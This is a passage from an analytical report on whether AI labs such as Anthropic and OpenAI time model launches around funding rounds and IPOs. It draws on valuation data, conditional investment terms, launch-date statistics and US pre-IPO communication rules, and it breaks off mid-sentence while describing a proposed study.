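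The closest comparison comes from medical devices that use AI. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, some more than once, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. After adjusting for testing, medical specialty and date of clearance, they found that the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for a public company's device as for a private company's.

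Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may have pushed listed companies to launch faster, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that listed companies sell more units, so more users find the faults. The result doesn't support the idea that private funding rounds are especially dangerous, since the companies that rely on them are in the group with few recalls. It can't show that they are safe either, because a faulty device that hardly anyone uses may never be recalled.

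There is better evidence that testing matters. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. However, only 43 of the 903 devices were recalled, and the estimates became very uncertain when the study accounted for other differences between the devices. The study did not look at how the manufacturers raised money.

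### What applies to AI labs

A drug company can hurry a weak drug into Phase II, but it can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it. The mistake mostly hurts investors, who lose money, and trial patients, who lose time and perhaps their health. An AI lab generally decides for itself when a model is ready, so a similar mistake could reach millions of users. AI medical devices are a closer match, because most of them reached the market by a route that doesn't require new tests on people. Even strict approval misses some problems. Serious faults in high-risk devices often appeared only after many patients had used them, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*.

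The workplace studies also suggest when financial pressure does the most harm. In Caskey and Ozel's data, the link between meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, in industries with strong unions, and at companies with large government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. AI labs have less of this protection when the people harmed are outside the company. Large customers could provide some by refusing to buy poorly tested models.

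Borrowers have to pay on a fixed date, whereas the shareholders who fund labs can wait. Cohn and Wardlaw's results therefore apply poorly to a lab with plenty of cash and few obligations. They are more relevant to OpenAI, whose spending commitments resemble debt in having fixed payment dates.

Most of these safety effects are also modest, at around 5% to 12%, and economists could detect them only because they had thousands of records. A study would need about 28,000 workers in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an injury rate of one in 24 from one in 27 at the usual standard of significance. The independent labs have launched far fewer models than that, so even if fundraising made their launches go wrong 12% more often, their record of failures would be too short to show it.

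## What do investors in AI labs pay for?

Investors might reward a launch as proof of a technical lead, or only for the sales it brings in. The prices they pay and the conditions in their contracts help show which.

### Run rates and revenue

Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from about $9bn at the end of 2025 to $47bn in May 2026 and more than $65bn at the end of July, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. Its revenue for all of 2025 was about $4.6bn, and it lost more than $8bn running the business that year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026).

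Growth explains most of the gap between $9bn and $4.6bn. If a company's sales climb in a straight line over a year from almost nothing to a pace of $9bn a year, the average pace is half that, so it takes in about $4.5bn. Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, so it started the year very low.

Later results also support Anthropic's run rates. Its revenue was $11.6bn in the second quarter of 2026 and $17bn in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Multiplied by four, these come to $46bn and $68bn, close to the run rates for May and July. The run rates described sales at the time fairly, but investors could not tell from them whether those sales would last.

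Run rates from different labs are still hard to compare, because no accounting standard defines the term. According to *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), companies usually annualise recent revenue but sometimes annualise bookings, which are orders customers have placed but may not have paid for. A growing company also gets a higher figure by multiplying its latest month's revenue by 12 than its latest quarter's by four. A lab that sells through a cloud company can count either everything the customer pays or only its own share. If the customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, one lab might report $100 and another $80. Before Anthropic published its accounts, an analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said outsiders didn't know how the company tracked its numbers.

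Press reports sometimes confuse run rate (annualised revenue) with revenue for the year. Free Press Journal reported that investors expected Anthropic to have revenue of $100bn to $120bn in 2026. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch*, gave the same range as the annualised revenue investors expected by the end of the year. Only Dina's version is plausible. Anthropic took in about $33bn in the first nine months, so it would need $67bn in the last quarter, about four times as much as in the quarter before, to reach even $100bn.

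The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic also depends on the date and the measure used. OpenAI led in the first quarter of 2026, with revenue of roughly $5.7bn to Anthropic's $4.8bn, according to press figures that Smalera collected. By August, Free Press Journal was reporting $40bn for OpenAI, which must be a run rate, and $65bn for Anthropic.

### The price of a dollar of sales

Dividing a company's valuation by its run rate shows how much investors pay for each dollar of annual sales. OpenAI's November figure uses the run rate it gave investors in September. Anthropic's latest run rate comes from *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026).

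| Date | Company | Valuation | Run rate | Source for run rate | Valuation ÷ run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $380bn | $14bn | Smalera | 27 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $965bn | $47bn | Smalera | 21 |
| November 2026 (IPO price) | Anthropic | about $1.5tn | $81bn | Dina | 19 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $852bn | $24bn | OpenAI | 36 |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $1.25tn | $50bn | Landymore | 25 |

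Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November, while its run rate rose almost sixfold, so sales growth more than accounts for the higher price. OpenAI's valuation rose by 47% while its run rate doubled. Both companies launched new models during these months, and investors paid less per dollar of sales each time. These five prices show no sign of a separate reward for launches, but they can't rule one out, because investors may have expected slower growth and lowered the prices enough to hide it.

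Even 19 times sales is a very high price. To defend it, a company needs a valuation narrative, an account of future growth that justifies a price far above what current earnings support. Anthropic projected revenue of about $190bn to $200bn in 2028, and its IPO valuation depended on such forecasts, according to Free Press Journal's summary of Reuters reporting. At a valuation of $2tn, a buyer would pay about ten times projected 2028 revenue, and at $1.5tn a little under eight times.

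The $965bn valuation in May depended on revenue even further in the future. PitchBook, which sells data on private companies, calculated that the valuation required revenue of $345bn to $450bn in 2030 and a gross margin of 40% to 50%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. PitchBook estimated Anthropic's at 44%. Shao (2026) reports in *Anthropic's third quarter results mean IPO math and history are not on its side* that an investor put it at 85% after the company published its accounts. The 85% leaves out the much larger cost of training and research. The gross margin now looks high enough, but nobody can check the 2030 revenue yet.

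Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told Shao that only 14 of 4,110 American IPOs from 1980 to 2024 valued the company at more than 40 times its past year's revenue. On average, those 14 stocks did worse than the wider market. Anthropic would pass that multiple at a valuation of about $1.41tn.

When so much of the price depends on distant years, a small change in expected growth can change the price a lot. A company will be 2.5 times as large after two years if it grows 12% a quarter, but only 2.1 times as large if it grows 10%. An investor who takes one weak quarter as a sign of that slower growth for the next two years will therefore cut the price by about 13%, far more than the shortfall in that quarter's sales. In Stein's model, this strong response to current results corresponds to a high α, which increases the pressure for good short-term results.

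### Do launches bring in the sales?

If investors pay for growth and launches cause that growth, investors reward launches indirectly. Campbell Hutcheson, a researcher at the group Epoch AI, told Shao that revenue growth often depends on being the first to reach a capability or product threshold, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT and Anthropic with its coding tool, Claude Code. He was explaining why a lab might overpay for computing power, but by the same reasoning a lab has a motive to launch before its rivals. Google has that motive too, because it wants the same customers.

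Anthropic's run rate grew unevenly in 2026. It rose by about $18bn between May and the end of July, by no more than about $6bn in August and September together, and by $10bn in October alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributed the slowdown largely to the models, saying that users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentioned problems with data retention in Anthropic's Fable model, and claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

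If Mowshowitz is right that three launches in a row failed to protect Anthropic's growth, a lab gains from releasing a model that customers prefer to the alternatives and may gain little from releasing one that isn't ready. Investors who look at sales would notice the difference within a quarter or two. That should discourage hurried launches somewhat, but it doesn't help if the lab needs to close a funding round next month.

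New models can also reduce revenue. Price cuts that came with new versions and contract discounts took about $600m off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Greater use brought in far more than that, so revenue still rose by $5.4bn. But the extra use was expensive to serve. Shao reported that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose 77% to $9.9bn, and that about half went on capacity rented at short notice and at high prices. Its operating margin, excluding share-based pay and some charitable costs, fell from 19% to 15%. A lab that launches before it has enough computing capacity may therefore show investors a lower margin even as its run rate rises.

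### The fall in Anthropic's expected valuation

According to Dina, six of Anthropic's backers told the Financial Times in August that they expected an IPO at $2tn or more. Investors were still hearing a figure close to $2tn in late September. By 10 November, even the top of Anthropic's planned price range valued it at about $1.4tn.

The third-quarter results came out between those dates. Quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 144% to 47%, with the company adding $5.4bn, down from $6.8bn the quarter before. The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?* reported that the slowdown would probably limit the valuation. Large investors then pressed for a price near the bottom of a $1.5tn to $2tn range, according to reporting cited by Shao.

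AI shares were falling anyway, so this may not be purely a penalty for slower growth. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes such as a company's future valuation, marked Anthropic down by only about 4% on the revenue news, according to Mowshowitz. Expectations for the IPO fell by 30%. The 4% probably understates Anthropic's own troubles, because bettors already knew its models had lost ground.

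Other companies' prices give a rough idea of how much of Anthropic's fall came from the wider market. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, dropped 21.4% in the month to 6 November (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). A similar drop would have taken Anthropic from $2tn to $1.57tn, leaving less than $0.2tn of its fall unexplained. However, Nvidia's price also depends on how much the labs spend, so news about the labs may have caused some of its fall.

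OpenAI is the other useful comparison because its growth was reportedly speeding up. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the business had grown 70% in the third quarter, but gave no dollar figure. Investors still valued the company at 11% less than the $1.4tn it reportedly sought, or 17% less than the $1.5tn in other accounts. Friar disputed those accounts and said the higher figure had come from a media report, not from OpenAI. OpenAI had also just lowered its annualised revenue figure.

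If the wider market caused all of OpenAI's shortfall and hit Anthropic equally hard, it accounts for between a third and a little over half of Anthropic's fall. The comparison with Nvidia suggests the market accounts for about 70%. Both methods attribute part of the fall, perhaps $200bn to $400bn, to Anthropic's own results, but neither can separate the effects of slower growth and higher costs.

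Part of the fall may have been a sales tactic. Jeff Zell of the research firm IPO Boutique told Reuters that asking for less than expected lets investors bid the price up (Dina). Investors did bid it up, and the first trade briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2tn (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares then lost much of that gain on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan). Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, also pointed to investors' worries about debt and spending on data centres, and to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive the week before.

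The company's valuation rose by a third and then lost about half of that gain, though its models and accounts had not changed between the night before and that morning. Swings that large make it hard to tell how much any one launch adds to a valuation. They also limit what a lab can gain by timing a launch to suit investors, since the valuation may move more in a day than the launch would move it.

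### Money that arrives only on conditions

For AI labs, conditional tranches come closest to textbook staged financing because the investor has to specify in advance what it wants to see.

The table lists the main promises to OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the American financial regulator, gives the terms of its investment in OpenAI. The Anthropic terms come from Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Anthropic Expand Strategic Collaboration* (2026) and Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). GeekWire gives the amounts that SoftBank and Nvidia put into OpenAI in 2026. The 2025 terms come from the companies' announcements at the time.

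| Investor and lab | Not tied to the condition | Conditional | What the conditional money depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, OpenAI (2025) | $20bn | up to $20bn | Corporate structure |
| Nvidia, OpenAI (2025, letter of intent) | — | up to $100bn | Computing capacity |
| SoftBank, OpenAI (2026) | $30bn | none reported | — |
| Nvidia, OpenAI (2026) | $30bn | none reported | — |
| Amazon, OpenAI (2026) | $15bn | $35bn | A US listing, or an undisclosed milestone |
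| Amazon, Anthropic (2026) | $5bn | up to $20bn | Commercial milestones, probably sales |
| Google, Anthropic (2026) | $10bn | $30bn | Undisclosed performance targets |

No published condition requires either lab to launch a model. But the three largest promises from 2026 all contain undisclosed terms. Those terms could require a launch, or a launch could help the lab meet a sales target.

In 2025 SoftBank made part of its investment in OpenAI, which a non-profit controlled, conditional on the company reorganising its business by the end of the year. OpenAI did so in October, and SoftBank paid the rest in December. This suggests that a lab will make large changes when an instalment depends on them, though OpenAI also needed a more conventional structure to go public one day. Nvidia planned to pay in stages as OpenAI installed each gigawatt of computers that used Nvidia chips, which would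 have rewarded OpenAI for buying hardware. The plan remained a letter of intent, and in 2026 Nvidia joined OpenAI's funding round instead.

Amazon's deal with OpenAI is the best documented. Amazon may buy the remaining $35bn of shares at any time. It must buy them if OpenAI goes public in the United States, or within five business days of notice that OpenAI has reached a milestone that Amazon blacked out in the public copy of the contract. The commitment ends on 31 December 2028 if neither happens.

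Before Amazon and OpenAI signed their deal, *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*, by Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes, reported that the money might depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined level at which AI matches human abilities. Altman later told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the milestone was something other than AGI. But Altman was talking about deals that end at AGI, so the deal could still include a payment triggered by reaching it. If the milestone is a technical result, OpenAI might be able to prove it in private tests without releasing anything.

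Another part of the deal comes closer to rewarding a launch. The $35bn commitment ends if a separate agreement between the companies ends, and under that agreement they are to build products together. One product is a system that lets AI agents remember earlier work. OpenAI expected to launch it within a few months of signing. If Amazon could cancel the agreement over a late product, OpenAI could lose the $35bn by missing a launch date. The companies have not published the cancellation terms, so this is only a possibility.

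The contract also refers to an undisclosed "Specified Event" that can delay the payment. OpenAI must make its best efforts to tell Amazon within two business days of senior managers learning of one. If serious safety failures count, the contract gives OpenAI a reason to test its models more carefully. But the clause could equally have nothing to do with safety.

Amazon will pay the same price per share for the later shares as it paid in March. At the price of OpenAI's November round, the later shares would be worth about $51bn. Because the price is fixed, OpenAI cannot get better terms on this instalment by impressing Amazon with a launch. A fixed price therefore removes one of the two incentives to launch in a normal funding round, the hope of a higher valuation, but leaves the fear of not getting the money.

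Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic in April 2026 at its February valuation. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that other investors were by then offering to value the company at more than $800bn, over twice as much. As part of Amazon's deal, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100bn on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. Google's deal included a large expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity. Anthropic probably accepted the lower price because it needed the chips. Investors who are also suppliers want a customer that will grow for years, and they can profit from its spending even if one model comes out late.

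Neither Amazon nor Google has spelled out its targets for Anthropic. Anthropic had not explained Google's targets in detail when ITPro published *Google once again ramps up funding for Anthropic*. The phrase "commercial milestones" in the Amazon deal suggests sales or cloud spending, and Google's "performance" could refer to the business or to the models. Anthropic can afford to miss both sets of targets for a while, because it had $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Shao, compared with the $50bn that depends on the targets. But Nolan reported that it has also committed to spending about $895bn, mostly on computing.

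Amazon held part of its earlier stake in Anthropic as convertible notes. Convertibles can discourage window dressing when the investor decides whether to convert, but a new funding round triggered the conversion of Amazon's notes, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years was half-built on a $16.8 billion paper gain from Anthropic*. If conversion follows automatically from a round, the notes don't give Anthropic that reason to avoid window dressing.

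### Labs that raised billions before they had a product

Safe Superintelligence has raised money while explicitly promising not to launch anything soon. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two others in June 2024 and announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Investors put in $1bn that September, reportedly at a valuation of $5bn, and another $2bn in April 2025 at a valuation of $32bn. The valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months without a launch or any sales. At the end of 2025 the company still had no product, and one of its founders had left for Meta.

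Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2bn at a $12bn valuation in July 2025. In October it launched its first product, Tinker, a service for customising existing models. In January 2026 two of its founders went back to OpenAI.

Reflection AI, founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, raised $2bn at an $8bn valuation in October 2025. Investors had valued it at about $0.5bn that March. In between, it had introduced an AI tool for understanding computer code, but it had not released a large model of its own. It raised the money to build one, and said it would make the model openly available in 2026.

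A lab can therefore raise a few billion dollars, or even multiply its valuation, without a launch. For these labs, the founders' careers gave investors evidence of the team's ability. Having led research at OpenAI or Google DeepMind is better evidence than releasing an unfinished model, which a weak team can also do. A lab with unknown founders lacks this evidence, and an early launch may be its only way to get noticed. Because these examples include only labs that raised money, they also leave out any that investors turned away for lack of a product.

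The sums are small compared with what the largest labs need. Safe Superintelligence's $3bn is about 2% of what investors committed to OpenAI in March 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic already had billions of dollars in sales by the time they raised tens of billions. But an established lab doesn't have to release everything it has. In April 2026, investors were offering to value Anthropic at more than $800bn while it kept its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release.

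Labs without products may also have only postponed the pressure to launch. Reflection's investors paid for a model with a public target date, and they could refuse to fund the next round if the model came late or performed badly. Safe Superintelligence set no date, so investors have a harder time saying that it has fallen behind.

### A lab that launched and still gave up

Inflection AI had well-known founders and released models steadily. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with the investor Reid Hoffman and the researcher Karén Simonyan. It launched a chatbot called Pi in May 2023 and raised $1.3bn the next month at a reported valuation of $4bn. It released a new model in November and another, Inflection-2.5, on 7 March 2024. Inflection said at the time that Pi had a million daily users.

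Twelve days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan, and most of Inflection's staff went with them. Microsoft reportedly paid the company about $650m, mainly for a licence to its models. Under new management, Inflection stopped trying to build the most advanced models and began selling AI services to businesses.

Pi was free, and Inflection had not found a way to earn enough from it to pay for ever larger models. Inflection's launches brought in users and helped it raise money once, but they did not produce the growing sales that later supported OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations. Releasing Inflection-2.5 a month earlier would not have produced those sales either.

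## Do model launches cluster around funding rounds?

Many AI models come out close to a funding round or a stock-market listing. Labs may time launches for investors, but the largest labs now launch so often that many of their models would do so anyway.

The table pairs the main funding rounds and listings of five labs with each lab's latest major launch on or before that date. Two extra rows show launches that came soon after a round or listing. Recent dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), and the rest come from announcements and press reports at the time.

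| Lab | Launch | Financing event | Launch came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Mixtral 8x7B, 8 December 2023 | Round, 11 December 2023 | 3 days before |
| Mistral AI | Mixtral 8x22B, 10 April 2024 | Round, 11 June 2024 | 62 days before |
| OpenAI | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | Round, 2 October 2024 | 20 days before |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | Round, 3 March 2025 | 7 days before |
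| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | Round, 31 March 2025 | 32 days before |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | Round, 2 September 2025 | 28 days before |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Medium 3.1, 12 August 2025 | Round, 9 September 2025 | 28 days before |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking, 6 November 2025 | Round, 31 December 2025 | 55 days before |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7, 22 December 2025 | Hong Kong IPO, 8 January 2026 | 17 days before |
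| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Round, 12 February 2026 | 7 days before |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | Round, 31 March 2026 | 26 days before |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | Round, 28 May 2026 | Same day |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Confidential IPO filing, 1 June 2026 | 8 days after |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | First $11bn of round, 6 November 2026 | 64 days before |
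| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | IPO terms, 10 November 2026 | 1 day before |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | First $11bn of round, 6 November 2026 | 11 days after |

Excluding the two extra rows, five of the 14 events had a major launch on the same day or in the week before. Four of those five were Anthropic's. None of OpenAI's four rounds did, although OpenAI has lately needed investors' money more than Anthropic has.

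### How often would this happen by chance?

Suppose a lab launches a model at random once every *T* days on average. The chance of no launch on a given day is about 1 − 1/*T*, so the chance of none for *w* days in a row is (1 − 1/*T*) multiplied by itself *w* times. That is very close to exp(−*w*/*T*), which gives:

chance of at least one launch = 1 − exp(−*w*/*T*)

If *T* is 42 days, the chance of a launch in the 7 days before a given round is 1 − exp(−7/42), or 15%. For the 28 days before, it is 49%.

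Anthropic launched models at about this pace until early 2026, then sped up. An older copy of its release notes starts with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025 and lists three more models, the last on 5 February 2026, for an average gap of 43 days. The next table repeats the calculation with real intervals. It counts new text models that ordinary customers could use and treats models released on the same day as one launch.

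| Lab and period | Average days between launches | Chance of a launch in 7 days | Chance in 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 to February 2026 | 43 | 15% | 48% |
| Anthropic, February to November 2026 | 25 | 24% | 67% |
| OpenAI, February to November 2026 | 28.5 | 22% | 63% |
| OpenAI, main models only, August 2025 to November 2026 | 67 | 10% | 34% |
| Mistral AI, January to December 2025 | 51 | 13% | 42% |
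| Zhipu, July 2025 to February 2026 | 66 | 10% | 35% |
| Moonshot AI, July 2025 to January 2026 | 67 | 10% | 34% |

If launches happened at random, at an average of one every 42 days, about two of the 14 events would have a launch in the week before them, and about seven would have one in the four weeks before. The actual counts are five and ten. However, labs don't launch at random. A lab that launched exactly every 42 days would have a 67% chance of a launch in any 28-day window, so about nine of the 14 events would have a launch in the four weeks before. The four-week count is therefore close to what a regular schedule would produce, but the one-week count is still higher than expected.

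### A fuller test on one lab

A table built around funding rounds leaves out launches that weren't near one. Anthropic's log allows a fairer count because it includes every Claude launch. It lists 12 between 1 January and 12 November 2026. In that time the company had six financing events: the February and May rounds, Amazon's investment on 20 April, Google's on 24 April, the June filing and the November IPO terms.

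Five of the 12 launches came within seven days before or after one of these events. About 20% of days in the period were that close to an event, so random dates would have produced 2.4 such launches on average, and five or more about 7% of the time.

The launches show a hint of clustering, but it depends heavily on the window. Four launches came within six days of a round or the filing, and chance would produce at least that many 15% of the time. Widening the window to eight days adds Opus 4.6, which came exactly seven days before a round, and Fable 5, which came exactly eight days after the filing. Chance would produce at least six launches in that wider window 3% of the time, so someone who chose the window after seeing the dates could make the result look weak or strong.

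Anthropic also launched models more often after its IPO filing, with four from January to May, before the filing, and eight from June to 12 November. OpenAI launched on five dates in each period. If Anthropic was trying to impress investors throughout its preparation for the IPO, its launches might have become more frequent without clustering around any one date, as in Stein's model of managers who know a share sale is coming. But chance could easily produce a split of four and eight, and Anthropic had other reasons to speed up. It had added the Fable models to its range and had just signed agreements for much more computing capacity, according to Anthropic (2026).

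### What the date of a round leaves out

A company announces a funding round after weeks or months of talks, so the launch that mattered to investors may have come much earlier. Investors had already committed $15bn of the $65bn that Anthropic announced in May, including $5bn from Amazon. OpenAI announced most of the money in its March 2026 round on 27 February, six days before it released GPT-5.4. The release therefore came after the largest investors had agreed to invest but before the round closed.

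OpenAI's autumn round offers at least five dates to choose from:

- In mid-September The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reported early talks, about two weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out.
- On the evening of 29 September in New York, Bloomberg reported a $30bn target in a story that became The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Sol the same day.
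- On 22 October Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round to tide it over*, reported that the round was about to close. GPT-6.1 Terra came out four days later.
- On 6 November Deutscher reported that the first $11bn had arrived. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Cyber, for approved security researchers, the day before.
- On 1 December the round was still open, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. GPT-6.2 was two weeks old.

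Every one of these dates has a launch within about two weeks. The result also depends on what counts as a launch. The first table puts GPT-4.5's release 32 days before OpenAI's March 2025 round, but counting OpenAI's very popular image generator as a launch would shorten the gap to six days.

A good model may also lead to the funding round. Investors hear that customers like a new model and offer a high price, which the lab accepts. The launch then comes shortly before the round, even though the lab set the date without considering investors. In Anthropic's May announcement, the founder of Altimeter Capital, a lead investor, credited Claude's latest advances with driving its adoption. A quotation in a press release is weak evidence of why anyone invested, but this explanation would produce the same dates as release pressure.

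Reporters notice launches that fall close to funding events. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, mentioned that Fable 5 came just over a week after the IPO filing. She did not say that the filing caused the launch, and she quoted an Anthropic manager, Dianne Na Penn, who said the company was releasing the model because it felt more confident in its safeguards. Opus 5 came out on 24 July, 53 days after the filing, so there was no close timing to report. With four well-separated events in a year and a launch every 25 days, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one launch will fall in the week before an event by coincidence.

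Fable 5 also had a long history before June. News of the more powerful class of models leaked in March, and Anthropic announced the first of them in April but limited access to it. The company already had the capability that later attracted attention, so the open question is when its safeguards were good enough, which we can't determine from a filing date.

### Rivals' launches

Launches also often come close to a competitor's. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other. On 22 September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 six days later, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.1 Sol the next day.

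For Anthropic's 12 launches, the median gap was 8 days to the nearest OpenAI launch and 18.5 days to Anthropic's own nearest financing event. This is weak evidence that launch timing is tied more closely to competition than to fundraising, because OpenAI had many more launches than Anthropic had financing events. That shortens the gaps even if the two companies' launch dates are unrelated. About 41% of all days in the period were within a week of an OpenAI launch, so 4.9 of Anthropic's 12 launches would be expected to fall that close by chance, and five did.

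| Anthropic launches, 1 January to 12 November 2026 | Real number | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Within 7 days of its own financing event | 5 | 2.4 |
| Within 7 days of an OpenAI launch | 5 | 4.9 |
| On the same day as an OpenAI launch | 2 | 0.5 |

After this adjustment, Anthropic's launches cluster slightly more, in weeks, around financing events than around OpenAI's launches. Same-day launches by the two companies are more common than expected, but two or more would happen by chance about 10% of the time, allowing for how rarely labs launch at weekends. The calculation treats all weekdays as equally likely, so it slightly underestimates the chance of a match if both companies prefer midweek.

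The exact times on 5 February are stronger evidence, because two companies are very unlikely to pick the same few minutes by accident. At least one probably knew about the other's plans or reacted to them. But a lab that moves an announcement by an hour, or even a day, still has almost as much time for testing, so close timing can show that labs compete for attention without showing that they cut tests.

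A search for launches within a week of each other can also miss launches that respond to a rival. 9to5Mac describes GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, as a "code red" response to Google's Gemini, but it came out 23 days after Gemini 3. Because building and releasing a model takes time, the launches that competition hurries most may come several weeks after the rival's.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), eight days after Claude Fable 5.2. The launch also came 11 days after OpenAI received the first $11bn of a funding round that was still open, and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI could have been responding to a rival's model, encouraging its own investors or drawing attention away from Anthropic's IPO, or it could simply have finished the model then.

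The contents of the launch suggest that it was a response to competition. Anthropic cut the price of its top model from $10 to $8 per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads) and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. Eight days later, OpenAI set the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, 20% below its predecessor's. OpenAI also said Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). But a company that planned a launch months earlier can still change a price or add a comparison in a few days.

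Labs can also compete with each other for funding. When Anthropic filed for its IPO, Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, described a race with OpenAI to go public and speculation that the first to list could reduce demand for the other's shares. A lab in such a race wants to beat its rival's model partly because both are seeking money from the same investors.

### What a company can announce before an IPO

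American law restricts what a company can say while it prepares to go public. The company can't offer shares to the general public until it has publicly filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can treat publicity that builds interest in the shares as an offer. Submitting a confidential draft, as Anthropic did on 1 June, does not lift this restriction.

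Several exceptions matter for AI labs:

- Rule 135 lets a company announce that it plans an offering, with a few basic facts. Anthropic (2026) used this rule for its June notice, which gave no price or number of shares and said that the IPO would depend on market conditions.
- Rule 169 lets a company that is new to the stock market keep publishing ordinary factual news about its business, including its products. It must have regularly published that kind of news before, in a similar way, and must aim it at customers and not at investors. The rule doesn't cover forecasts or news about the offering.
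- Rule 163B lets the company and its banks sound out large professional investors in private, before or after the filing.

After the public filing, the company can pitch its shares more openly, but written offers must follow rules on what a prospectus must contain. A company that breaks the rules may have to delay its IPO or buy back shares from investors who ask. In 2004 Google added a *Playboy* interview with its founders to its prospectus because the magazine had published it during the restricted period.

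These rules restrict what a lab says but don't stop it from releasing a model. Anthropic could launch Fable 5 eight days after its filing because product launches were a normal part of its business, but it could not safely have told the public that the model would double its revenue and make its shares a good buy.

The rules might slightly discourage a sudden burst of publicity, because a company with a steady record of launches is safer if it keeps to that pattern. But they might also encourage a launch while managers can't talk freely about the future, because it is one of the few impressive things the company can still do in public. Private meetings under Rule 163B weaken that motive by letting a lab discuss its progress with large investors without releasing a model publicly.

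Anthropic's IPO was far advanced by 9 November. Preliminary terms went to banks that night, hours after the launch of Fable 5.2, and the bankers then withdrew them, according to emails that Reuters saw and Dina described. The next day Anthropic filed an updated prospectus with a price range, but the final price had not been set. A model launched that late could still affect what investors would pay, but not the sales figures in the prospectus.

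### A study that would settle more

No published study appears to have compared AI labs' planned launch dates with their fundraising. The date in a model's technical name doesn't show when the lab planned to launch it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's technical name, for example, ends in 20250929, the day Anthropic launched it.

A better study would collect the following for every model, including any the lab cancelled:

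- the planned launch date, recorded at a fixed stage such as the end of training, and every later change to it
- the actual launch date
- the tests the lab planned, the tests it finished before launch, and the days it spent on them
- how many months the lab could operate on its cash, and the dates when talks with investors began and ended
- which rival launches managers knew about or expected at the time

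The researchers would then look at the days of testing each lab cut, meaning planned days minus actual days. A simple version of the calculation is:

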